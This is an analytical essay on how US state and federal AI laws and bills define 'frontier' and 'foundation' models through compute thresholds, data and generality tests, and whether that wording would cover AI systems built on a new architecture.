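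The law also uses the term "foundation model" separately in a few minor ways. It encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report serious incidents involving foundation models below the threshold. If a company argues that its model only repeated dangerous information available elsewhere, that information must be publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model", so another chatbot's answer does not count. In the opening findings, the legislature also acknowledged that foundation models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

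### New York's two versions

New York's RAISE Act went through the same change in a few months. The text that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 resembled SB 1047 and defined a frontier model as an AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It set no condition on data or generality, so it would have covered the weather model if the computing had cost enough.

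The December text had a route for knowledge distillation instead of SB 1047's route for fine-tuning. A developer distills a large model by having it answer many prompts and then training a smaller model to give similar answers. The smaller model can acquire much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the computing. New York's lawmakers therefore also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. At a dollar per 10¹⁸ operations, that is 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the main threshold. Most of the Act's duties applied to companies that had passed a separate spending level, so a small firm that distilled someone else's model would generally not have been subject to them.

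This was the most direct attempt in any of the texts to deal with capable models that need little computing of their own to train, but it depended on a particular technique. The Act defined knowledge distillation as a "supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. A developer might have the small model write its own answers, use the large model to grade them, and train the small model on the grades by reinforcement learning. The small model would still be learning from the large one, but a lawyer could argue that this is not supervised learning.

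Hochul had signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the amendment, which adopted California's wording. She had presented the agreement as a common benchmark for the two states, so New York seems to have added the data-and-generality test to match California. If so, New York's use of the test is weak evidence that anyone independently decided a compute threshold needed it.

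California's definition does not mention distillation, so a rule on distilled models needs a separate clause. SB 53's counting rule does not really cover them, because it counts operations used to modify "a preceding foundation model", and distillation normally leaves the larger model unchanged and trains a separate one. A distilled model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations of its own would be far below the threshold, unless a court were willing to count the larger model's training as well.

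### The wording reaches Congress

California's definition also appears in Illinois's SB 315 and in a U.S. House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. The draft is dated 2 June 2026, the day President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Unlike the order, it repeats California's three conditions word for word and uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A second House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), followed in July.

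The wording of the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which had no bill number, could matter a good deal because one section concerns the "federalization" of state laws on AI model development. If Congress replaced those laws with a single federal one, the federal definition would apply. The drafters changed California's text in a few places where they may not have meant to change the result.

California's counting rule includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". The House draft replaces the last item with "other substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Releasing weights takes no training computing. If a developer improved a model by a new method other than fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, California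 would count the operations as long as the change was material, but the draft would count them only if the change also fit a definition written with deployment in mind. The draft therefore covers new training methods less well than California's rule does, though probably by accident.

Another change has the opposite effect. The draft defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has revenue above a set floor. The company need not have used 10²⁶ operations itself. Company B in the example above added the last 2 × 10²⁵ operations to somebody else's model, so it would probably be a frontier developer if its revenue was above the floor. The floor excludes hobbyists. How to count the operations is still somewhat unclear, because the draft includes modifications to "such model", while California's definition refers to "a preceding foundation model".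 A company might argue that its further-trained version is a new model with a new original run.

The draft also defines an AI model more narrowly, as a set of parameter values calculated by machine learning, and every other term in the definition depends on that meaning.

### Did the wording become more neutral?

The table shows the main way a model can fall under each text. For the executive order, it combines the description in section 3(k) with the interim reporting threshold, though it was never clear how the two were related.

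| Text | Data and generality | Self-supervision | Parameters | Capability | Operations | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | broad data; wide range of contexts | "generally" | at least tens of billions | serious risk to security or public safety | more than 10²⁶ | none |
| SB 1047, February 2024 | none | none | none | similar benchmark performance, as an alternative to the operations test | more than 10²⁶ | none |
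| SB 1047, June 2024 | none | none | none | none | more than 10²⁶ | more than $100 million |
| SB 53, enacted 2025 | broad data set; general output; wide range of tasks | none | none | none | more than 10²⁶ | none |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | none | none | none | none | more than 10²⁶ | more than $100 million |
| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | as in SB 53 | none | none | none | more than 10²⁶ | none |
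| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | as in SB 53 | none | none | none | more than 10²⁶ | none |

The table partly supports the view that the definitions steadily improved as drafters removed references to one way of building AI, until only a neutral number remained. Self-supervision and the parameter floor, the elements most closely tied to the language models of 2023, appear in the executive order but in none of the later texts in the table.

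The column for data and generality does not fit the pattern, because it is empty for SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act but has entries again for the laws that succeeded them. The most neutral main definition, which used only a count of operations and a dollar cost, came early, and California and New York both later moved away from it.

The bare definitions were not entirely neutral about training technique either. SB 1047 named fine-tuning and the first RAISE Act named distillation in their secondary routes to coverage, so a developer who got the same result by another technique might have avoided the rule. SB 53 names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but its list ends with any other material modification, so a developer can't avoid the rule just because the list doesn't name their method.

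So the later wording depends less on how a developer trains a model and more on what the model learns from and what it is for. Because SB 53 requires a model to meet both this description and the compute threshold, the description can only shrink the set of covered models. A model far above the threshold can fall outside the definition because its data were not "broad" or its developer did not design it to be general. The company with the weather model would have needed to dispute the arithmetic under SB 1047, but under SB 53 it can accept the compute count and argue about the meaning of three undefined phrases in the description.

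## The view that the definitions assume language-model training

Several critics think lawmakers have defined powerful AI models too much in terms of how developers built them in the early 2020s. An equally dangerous system built another way may not fit parts of the definition, and the law may not apply to it.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a similar case involving computers. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many theoretical operations it could perform per second. Commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

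An imaginary AI system illustrates the worry. A company starts with an untrained program and lets it practise in thousands of simulated offices and computer networks, where it earns rewards for finishing tasks. The system stores what it learns as a library of short computer programs, which it writes, tests and reuses, and it keeps adding to the library after release. By release, the company has used 2 × 10²⁶ operations on training, and the system can write software, manage projects and break into a hospital's network. This "library system" is about as dangerous as a leading language model, but its training shares hardly any steps with a language model's.

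### Who makes the argument

Caputo (2025) makes the broadest version of the argument. Very large pretraining runs need resources that a government can track, and scaling laws (formulas relating a model's performance to its size, data and computing power) roughly predict how capable the resulting model will be. Regulators can therefore prepare for new risks in advance and concentrate on the few large companies able to create them. Caputo saw growing evidence that these conditions were ending, with serious consequences for rules that depend on them, including Executive Order 14110. His argument is about scale and compute thresholds rather than single phrases such as "broad data set".

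Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make a related argument against any rule triggered by a property of the model. They expect training compute to become a worse guide if developers find more efficient architectures, or if progress comes from neurosymbolic methods, which combine neural networks with explicit logical rules. They also think "training compute" will get harder to define. Ball later praised SB 53 for its technical sophistication, although its main trigger is a property of the model.

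Both works are mostly about computing. The points below about individual words come from reading the laws, except where a critic is named.

### Which words decide coverage

The critics' case is much stronger for scope words, which help decide whether a law covers a model, than for duty words. A model may fall outside the law entirely if a scope word no longer fits, but if a duty word no longer fits, the developer is still covered and one of its duties has nothing to apply to.

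| Term | Step of the recipe it comes from | Where it appears | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| self-supervision | the pretraining task | Executive Order 14110 | scope |
| tens of billions of parameters | choosing the size of the network | Executive Order 14110 | scope |
| "broad data set" | collecting text for pretraining | SB 53 and its copies; "broad data" in the order | scope |
| "original training run" and later modifications | pretraining, then post-training | SB 53 and its copies | scope, through the count of operations |
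| fine-tuning | post-training | SB 1047; SB 53 and its copies | scope, but only one item in a list in SB 53 |
| knowledge distillation | making a small model from a finished large one | RAISE Act, December 2025 version | scope, as an extra route |
| model weight | the numbers that training leaves behind | Executive Order 14110; SB 53 and its copies | duty, except in the House draft of June 2026 |

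### Self-supervision and the parameter count

The library system learned from rewards rather than by predicting hidden words, so on a strict reading it did not use self-supervision. It might also have few numerical parameters, since most of its knowledge is in program code. It could therefore fail to meet two of the five elements in the order's description of a dual-use foundation model, no matter how well it could break into hospital computer systems.

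The drafters could have mentioned self-supervision without requiring it, as the EU's AI Act does. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model covers a model that displays significant generality, "including where" developers trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, so a model trained in some other way can still qualify. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues reproduce the definition in *Lineage Entries*, a set of commentaries on legal definitions of AI.

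These two elements are the clearest examples of the critics' complaint, but they may never have affected whether anyone had to report, because the order was unclear about how its description related to its interim compute threshold. *Legal Considerations* takes the threshold to be the sole test for general-purpose models, at least for the reporting duties. On that reading, the library system's 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have been enough to require reporting, regardless of its training method or parameter count.

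The same paper mildly defends counting parameters because the number is objective, can be checked and tends to rise with capability, and because a partly redundant measure can be a useful backup. A backup works better if it gives regulators a second way to cover a model. In the order's description, the parameter count was an additional condition, so it could only exclude models.

Later US definitions have dropped both elements. Miranda Bogen, who wrote the SB 53 commentary in *Lineage Entries* and directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, sees California's text as the Stanford definition with its "technical implementation details" removed.

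### Broad data set

California did keep one part of the Stanford description that comes from pretraining. Its phrase "trained on a broad data set" fits language models well, because their developers start by collecting a huge body of text. The library system had no such collection, so its company could say that the system learned from experience and that a "data set" is something a developer has before training begins.

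I expect this argument would fail in court, though it isn't silly. California could reply that the observations and rewards from the simulations are data, and that SB 53 doesn't require the data to exist before training. The statute also counts the operations used in reinforcement learning, where a model often learns from material it produces during training. It would be odd for the legislature to count those operations but not treat the material as data.

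The word "broad" could be a bigger problem than "data set". Suppose the company had used only simulated computer networks, and the system had also become good at planning and persuasion. It would have broad abilities without, arguably, having been trained on broad data. Language models usually have both, because a model has to learn about many subjects to predict text from the whole web. The definition treats breadth of data as a separate condition, so a system that generalized unusually well from narrow training could fall outside it.

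Bogen calls this phrase and the two that follow it in the definition, "generality of output" and "wide range of distinctive tasks", under-defined, and expects disputes over all three. *Legal Considerations* is less critical of this sort of wording. It accepts that features of the data other than size are harder to measure, but notes that they can capture what a number can't.

The main reply to the critics is that lawmakers wanted a narrow law. A foundation model must meet all three conditions, and each extra condition excludes some models that nobody meant to regulate, such as the weather model. Bogen calls SB 53's definition of a frontier model "quite narrow, on purpose". Senator Wiener said he wanted to cover only a small number of well-resourced companies and their most advanced models. In its findings, the legislature also mentions the need to avoid burdening smaller companies behind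 the frontier.

*Legal Considerations* explains the trade-off using two versions of SB 1047. The early version covered models that met either a compute threshold or a performance test, which reduced the risk of missing dangerous models. The later version added a cost test that models had to meet as well as the compute threshold, to avoid covering harmless ones. Lawmakers who require a model to meet every test accept that some dangerous models will not be covered.

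This is a good reason to exclude a weather model, but a much weaker reason to exclude the library system, which has a large developer and the abilities the law is about. The conditions exclude models based on their data and purpose, which only loosely indicate whether a model is harmless. The findings say the law may need extending to foundation models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier, but they do not mention dangerous models that aren't foundation models.

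### The original training run and what comes after it

SB 53's count of operations starts with "the original training run" and adds those used in later modifications. This fits a language model well, since pretraining is one long, identifiable run followed by post-training, but it is a poorer fit for a system that never stops learning.

Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if frontier models begin to learn continuously after release. Should the law then count every operation used to run them? Take the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section, which needs 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining. Suppose it also learns from everything it writes, at 8 operations per parameter per token, and writes a trillion tokens a day. It has 9.37 × 10²⁵ operations left before it reaches the threshold:

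9.37 × 10²⁵ / (8 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹²) ≈ 167 days

The model would become a frontier model about five and a half months after release, without a new version or a new training run. If the law counted all the operations used to run the model, even a copy that learned nothing would reach the threshold in under two years, at 2 operations per parameter. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a rule this wide would cover too many models to separate the capable ones from the rest.

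California would probably count the computing power a model uses to learn but not the power it uses in ordinary operation, because the statute includes reinforcement learning and does not mention inference. The reporting deadline is harder to apply. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A model that crosses the threshold while people are already using it has no obvious deployment date, and each day's learning may be too small to look like a substantial modification.

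Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer who uses a covered model to discover a far more efficient architecture, then trains a new model with that architecture using too little computing to reach the threshold. They ask whether the new model should count as covered because a covered model helped to invent it. In California the answer appears to be no, because operations count only if they are used to train the model itself or to modify an earlier model, and the operations used to discover the architecture did neither.

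#### What counts as fine-tuning

The texts do not use "fine-tuning" consistently. The Commerce Department's proposed rule gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of what happens during fine-tuning, so it used the word for post-training in general. SB 53 lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately, which suggests a narrower meaning. Neither SB 53 nor the two House bills define the term.

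In California this probably doesn't matter, because "other material modifications" covers whatever the first two items miss. The term "fine-tuning" mattered more under SB 1047, because fine-tuning with enough computing was the only way a developer could turn someone else's covered model into a new covered model of its own. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations required but, as *Legal Considerations* notes, not the rest of the definition. If developers had found a better way to improve finished models, the legislature would have had to amend the law to cover it.

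The House bills bring some of this problem back. Their lists end with "other substantial modification", which, as the previous section explained, means a change in how a developer deploys a model. The bills also define that term only "with respect to a frontier model". This is circular, because one must add up a model's substantial modifications to find out whether it is a frontier model, but only a frontier model can have any. A court would probably find a way around this, but a company just below the threshold could use the literal wording to exclude the operations it used for a new technique.

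The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) at least offers a way to fix this, by giving a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write criteria for what would count as a substantial modification.

#### Knowledge distillation

New York's first text named knowledge distillation as an additional way for a model to be covered, so a model outside that term would have missed only that additional way. This has mattered little since March 2026, when New York removed the provision. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado argues that compute thresholds miss models that get their abilities from larger ones. Her examples are distillation; quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer digits; pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little; and sparse upcycling, which turns an existing model into a mixture-of-experts model.

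SB 53 treats distillation differently from the other three techniques. A quantized, pruned or upcycled model starts from the larger model's parameters, so it looks like a modification of that model, and the operations from the original training run still count. A distilled model has its own, much smaller count of operations. Maldonado's criticism is therefore right about distillation but weaker for the other three, at least when the company that trained the original model makes the new version.

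Distillation also shows that a law can depend too heavily on current techniques even when no new architecture is involved. The small distilled model can be an ordinary transformer trained to predict text. It falls outside the definition because SB 53's drafters assumed that a model gets its abilities mainly from its own training run.

### Model weights

SB 53 narrows the executive order's definition of a model weight to numbers adjusted through training. A value that an engineer typed in and never changed would therefore be a weight under the order but not under SB 53. The Commerce Department's proposed rule instead limited the term to neural networks.

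California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or copying. It also requires all frontier developers to report unauthorized access to weights if it results in death or bodily injury. If the law covered the library system, its developer could truthfully explain how it protected a handful of numbers without mentioning the program library, the part a thief would want.

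If someone stole the library and used it to injure one person, the state might never hear about the theft. No weights would be missing, and the injury might be too small to count as one of the law's other kinds of reportable incident, most of which involve catastrophic risk or loss of control. But the law would not fail entirely, because the company would still have to provide California with its transparency reports and a summary of its risk assessments.

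The gap would be wider under the House bills, because they would make unauthorized access to weights reportable even if nobody was harmed. A company would have to report the theft of a language model's weights at once, but the theft of the program library only if another category covered it.

Lawmakers could easily fix this, for example by referring to "model weights or any other stored information that gives the model its capabilities". A word that determines which systems the definition covers is harder to rewrite, because the new wording may cover many other systems.

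### What counts as an AI model

Every definition of a foundation model begins with an AI model, so a system that isn't one never reaches the questions about data and tasks. The texts define the term quite differently:

- Executive Order 14110 covered a component of an information system that uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to produce outputs from inputs.
- SB 53 covers an engineered or machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs able to influence physical or virtual environments.
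- The June discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives covers a set of parameter values or weights that defines a mathematical function, if a machine-learning process calculated the values from training data.
- The FRONTIER Act gives the term whatever meaning it has in 15 U.S.C. 9401, a section of federal law on AI research.

The library system is an AI model under the first two definitions. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows that the state's definition of an AI model does not mention training or any particular kind of stored knowledge. Training becomes a requirement only for a "foundation model".

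SB 53 may still cover less than its broad definition suggests. Bogen doubts that it covers the software around a model, such as routers that choose which model answers a question, or groups of small models that are dangerous only together. The word "system" seems broad enough to include both, but the statute elsewhere refers to harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software", which implies that the model and the software around it are separate.

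The critics' best example in a current text is the June draft, which uses "weight" to define what it covers, while California uses the word only in setting out duties. A program library is not a set of parameter values, so the library system would probably not be an "artificial intelligence model" under the draft. It would then be neither a foundation model nor a frontier model, regardless of what it could do or how much computing went into it.

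The draft does not require a neural network, so an old-fashioned statistical model with a few fitted numbers would pass. A system combining a neural network with hand-written logic would be partly covered, because the network has parameter values. But the network would have to meet the other tests by itself, even if it were dangerous only in combination with the logic.

Oddly, the same draft defines "artificial intelligence" very broadly, covering systems designed to think or act like a human, "including cognitive architectures and neural networks". A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole thinking system, often built from explicit rules and memories, and the library system could well be one. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reproduces nearly identical wording from the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, so the drafters seem to have copied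 this part. The broad definition doesn't help here, because the definition of a foundation model uses the narrower term.

The FRONTIER Act has a different problem because the section it refers to does not appear to define "artificial intelligence model". The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2022), the official text of section 9401, has eleven entries, including "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" but not that term. A later copy, Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, lists no amendment since Congress enacted the section in 2021.

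The June draft would amend section 9401 by adding definitions of "AI interpretability" and "adversarial robustness". It renumbers the later entries to make room for five new ones but inserts only these two. The other three may once have included a definition of "artificial intelligence model", though this is a guess.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act without adding the missing definition, courts would have to work out the undefined term's ordinary meaning. They would probably start from the section's definition of artificial intelligence, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a set of "human-defined objectives". The library system would fit that fairly well, since its company chose the rewards. The FRONTIER Act may therefore accidentally cover more kinds of system than the earlier draft, but companies would not know until someone went to court.

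### Who could correct the words

Federal agencies had more room to fill such gaps before *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) slightly overstates the change when it tells legislators that they must now get definitions right in the text because they can no longer leave the job to agencies. According to *Legal Considerations*, Congress can still explicitly tell an agency to define a term. But a power to update a compute threshold might not let the agency consider other factors if the technology changed.

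Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but could not lower it or change the three conditions for a foundation model. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review is meant to ensure that "frontier model" still applies to "foundation models at the frontier", and the terms to be reconsidered do not include "foundation model".

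## The view that the tests that matter would survive a new architecture

Defenders of the current definitions can accept most of the critics' examples and still think the definitions would apply to a new architecture. Some of the wording comes from language-model training, but the most important parts do not. The library system learned from rewards and stores its knowledge as short programs, but its company trained it with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, designed it for many kinds of work and can set it new tasks. It therefore passes SB 53's tests for compute, generality and adaptability, and only the "broad data set" requirement is open to dispute.

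Defenders can also argue that if a test stops working, someone can revise it. How reassuring this is depends on who has the power to revise the test and what they may change.

### Counting operations without knowing the design

Any program that learns on a digital computer does so through operations that its developer can count. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the fullest case for using this count. They deliberately leave open whether the operations are integer, floating-point or of some other kind, because hardware may change. For the same reason, they would have preferred the EU's AI Act to say "operations" instead of "floating-point operations". The US texts cover both integer and floating-point operations.

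The formula C ≈ 6ND works only for familiar kinds of network, but a developer can also calculate the total from the hardware:

C = n × r × u × t

Here n is the number of chips, r is the top speed of each chip in operations per second, u is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve, and t is the time in seconds. Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI in the early 2020s. Its top speed is 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so at full speed it can do about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At 40% of that speed, 25,000 of these chips would take about a year to reach 10²⁶ operations.

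This calculation does not depend on what the chips are running. A cloud company could check a customer's total without seeing the model's design or training data, whereas an outsider checking a capability test may have to rerun it.

The method is harder to apply to unusual hardware such as analogue chips. These chips multiply numbers by passing currents through circuits, so a company that trained a system on them could argue that it had used neither integer nor floating-point operations.

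### Generality, adaptability and the word "generally"

SB 53's phrases "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" don't mention a type of network or a training method. A court could apply them to the library system by looking at what the system does and what its company built it to do. It could apply the similar phrase in Executive Order 14110, "applicable across a wide range of contexts", the same way.

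The term "adaptable" goes back to Stanford researchers who had in mind an unfinished model that people often train further. The library system adapts by writing itself a new program, but it is still adaptable in the ordinary sense.

"Designed" is more awkward, because it depends on the company's intentions. Suppose a company built a system only to defend computer networks, and it turned out to also be good at planning and persuasion. The company could say it never designed the system to be general, whether or not the system was a transformer, so this is a weakness in the definition rather than a bias towards one architecture.

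The order's phrase "generally uses self-supervision" is harder to defend as neutral, though there is a reasonable argument that it is neutral. "Generally" qualifies only self-supervision, not the conditions that a model be trained on broad data and have tens of billions of parameters. The drafters could have left the word out if they had wanted to make self-supervision a strict requirement. On this reading, the library system could be an exception.

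The reply is that the phrase would have no effect as a condition if it never excluded a model. Both sides rely on the principle that every word in a legal text should have some effect. I find the argument from the hedge slightly more convincing, because the order was about dangerous capability and the training method had no obvious bearing on it.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler connect training compute to risk in three steps. More compute tends to reduce a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risks. None of these steps is reliable, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and want to use it only to choose which models deserve a closer look. A company above the threshold would notify the government and test its model, and the results would determine which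 safeguards it needed.

The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise treats the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes a two-stage system in which the operation count determines which models are evaluated, and the results determine whether a company may release them.

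Regulators use such filters in other fields. In Heim and Koessler's examples, the US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full ecological risk assessment only after finding that the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. The EU places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in its member states, and does not first have to show that a particular platform is harmful.

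A first filter also has to work early. A company has to plan and pay for its computing before training begins, but test results come too late. An early version of SB 1047 had this problem. It exempted models with no hazardous capabilities, but developers had to decide whether a model qualified before they trained it. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22", since a developer would have to train the model to find out whether the exemption applied.

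The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption in June 2024, but its second reason for doing so fits the filter argument less well. The committee wrote that the bill rested on the idea that advanced models are "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold", so exempting some of them made little sense. If the threshold is only a filter, a developer whose model turns out to be harmless should have a way to have it exempted. The EU's AI Act offers this by letting a company above its threshold present evidence that its model poses no systemic risk.

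The second stage tests only models that cross the compute threshold, so it cannot catch a dangerous model that stays below it. It can clear a harmless model that crosses the threshold, as the weather model could have under SB 1047, after the company does some unnecessary testing and paperwork. The filter argument is therefore a good answer to people who think compute thresholds cover too much, but the critics in the previous section mostly worry about systems that the definitions would miss.

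Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous, and expect other laws to deal with part of the problem. They think most AI rules, including those on discrimination and copyright, should not depend on compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* adds that a court hearing a negligence claim could treat training compute as one sign of the harm a developer should have foreseen, even if no statute set a threshold. A system outside the definitions would thus still face ordinary liability. But a negligence case usually comes after someone has been hurt, and the definitions are meant to make companies look for dangers earlier.

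### What the bills' authors said

In his statement on SB 1047, Senator Wiener described guardrails for "the largest, most powerful AI systems". He seems to have assumed that size and power go together, as they mostly did among the leading language models of the time.

When Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft in June 2026, they said that AI policy could only be "built to last if it's written by both parties", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. They were referring to political support for the policy.

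These remarks don't address what would happen under a new architecture. The tests may be fairly neutral simply because legislators wanted something companies could measure easily.

### What the tests still take for granted

A developer can add up its training operations only if it knows where training begins and ends. As Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out, the end is hard to find when a system keeps learning after release. It can also be unclear when training begins and which operations count as part of it.

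Suppose the company behind the library system used 1.5 × 10²⁶ of its 2 × 10²⁶ operations to run the simulated offices and networks, and the other 5 × 10²⁵ on the program that learned from them. The system is at twice the threshold if the simulations count as training, and at half the threshold if they don't. California would have a decent argument for counting them, because the system could not have learned without them, but SB 53's term "original training run" does not settle whether they count. The question hardly arises for language models, because pretraining uses text that already exists.

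The defenders' method of counting compute is based on how language models are trained. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators also count only that run. They argue that researchers established the relationship between compute and performance for pretraining, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the operations, and that repeating the count for every fine-tuned version would be a burden.

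They mention one exception, a small robotics model called Swift, whose fine-tuning took about twice as many operations as its pretraining. The exception mattered little for the general-purpose models they were writing about in 2024, but a system that learned mainly from experience could be much more like Swift. The library system had no pretraining, so under their method its company might report zero operations. SB 53 also counts later training, so it depends less on the training recipe than the method these defenders proposed.

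A company that builds on someone else's model may also not know how many operations the original developer used. Lawfare gives the example of Airbnb, which uses the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba and might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning them for customer service. Under the wording of SB 53, Airbnb probably would not qualify, since what counts is the computing that the company itself used.

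The defenders' largest assumption is that computing power and danger will stay connected. Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold is hard to evade because a developer who uses less computing will usually get a weaker model. But they say this holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", which leaves out a developer who changes either. If a new design achieved the same abilities with a hundredth of the computing, a system that would once have needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations would need only 2 × 10²⁴. The legal test would still have a clear meaning, because the developer could still count operations, but it would be of little use because it would no longer cover the system.

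Heim and Koessler concede that training compute will become a worse guide if another approach replaces deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) or if pretraining matters less to a model's final abilities. In 2024, they expected any such change to be gradual.

Their discussion of biology suggests they would want to know whether models built with a new approach become riskier as developers use more computing. They think a threshold for a specialized field makes sense only if this is true of models in that field. They were unsure whether it was true of specialized biological tools, which generally need about a hundredth of the computing of general-purpose models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* is cautiously hopeful that researchers could study how a new algorithm improves with scale and perhaps predict its performance. Someone would then have to change the legal threshold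 to match.

### Who can revise the definitions

Arnold and Bernardo (2025) call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, their comment on the draft report of the expert group that Governor Newsom convened. They expect a law that isn't updated to stop covering the right systems. They acknowledge that companies dislike surprises, legislators fear giving agencies too much discretion, and agencies may lack the necessary expertise. They suggest regular reviews, fixed criteria, proper staffing and a purpose clause to limit how far an update can go.

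Like NTIA, Heim and Koessler see reasons to raise or lower a compute threshold. For example, they would raise it if large models proved harmless. They recommend that officials check at least every couple of months whether a change is needed.

They also describe a threshold that moves automatically, such as a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. If that model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. It would adjust to growth in computing but not to a new design that needed much less of it.

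None of the US texts has an automatic threshold, and the powers they give to officials differ a good deal.

| Text | Who acts | What they can do | Can they change the description of the model? | Can they widen coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Secretary of Commerce | set technical conditions for reporting | no | yes, though perhaps only within the description |
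| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency, from 2027 | set two compute thresholds | no; the bill had no such description | yes, within the limits of the cost tests |
| SB 53 | Department of Technology | recommend changes to three definitions | no; "foundation model" is not one of the three | no, only the legislature can |
| RAISE Act, as amended | office in the Department of Financial Services | make rules to implement the Act | probably not | probably not |
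| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | director of a federal AI centre, by 2028 | recommend changes to key definitions | no, only Congress could | no, only Congress could |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | raise numerical thresholds | no | no |

#### Commerce and SB 1047

The Secretary of Commerce had the broadest power. The 2023 order required the Secretary to define and regularly update the "technical conditions" for reporting. This phrase isn't limited to operations, so the Secretary could arguably have added a capability test or lowered the compute threshold. The Secretary could not change the description of a dual-use foundation model, which was in another section. The Department's proposed reporting rule kept the figure of 10²⁶, and the Department lost its power under the order when President Trump revoked the order.

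The final draft of SB 1047 appears to have had an updating mechanism beyond an adjustment for inflation, although Arnold and Bernardo say it did not. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* reproduces a text that includes the late cost condition for fine-tuning, and that text lets the Government Operations Agency set the compute threshold from 1 January 2027. According to the bill's official digest, the bill also required the agency to update the definition of a covered model every year, subject to approval.

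Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, compared this power to the Commerce Department's, but California's was narrower. In the June 2024 version, any update had to consist of a compute threshold for new models and another for fine-tuning, and had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards. If the state adopted no regulation, the original numbers would stay in force.

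The state could have lowered these compute thresholds, but the cost test would often have cancelled the effect. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10²⁶ run costs about $70 million, on what they admit is an optimistic assumption about prices. At that rate, the $100 million required by the cost test buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, so a new model would have needed that many to be covered even if the agency had cut the compute threshold to 10²⁵. Lowering the threshold would have widened coverage of new models only if computing cost more than a dollar per 10¹⁸ operations. The agency had slightly more room on fine-tuning, where the final cost condition was $10 million. At Heim and Koessler's price, it could have lowered that threshold from 3 × 10²⁵ to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ before cost became the limit.

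#### SB 53's annual recommendations

SB 53 initially let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. In the July 2025 version, that definition contained the compute threshold. Legislators replaced this power with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

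The California Department of Technology's web page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* says the Department must recommend "whether and how" to update the definitions. The state's register entry, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists a report due every January from 2027, with no end date. The Department can only send its advice to the legislature, although Lawfare says that it "can update" the definition. If a bill based on the first report followed SB 53's timetable, with a signature in the autumn and effect from January, the definition would change in 2028.

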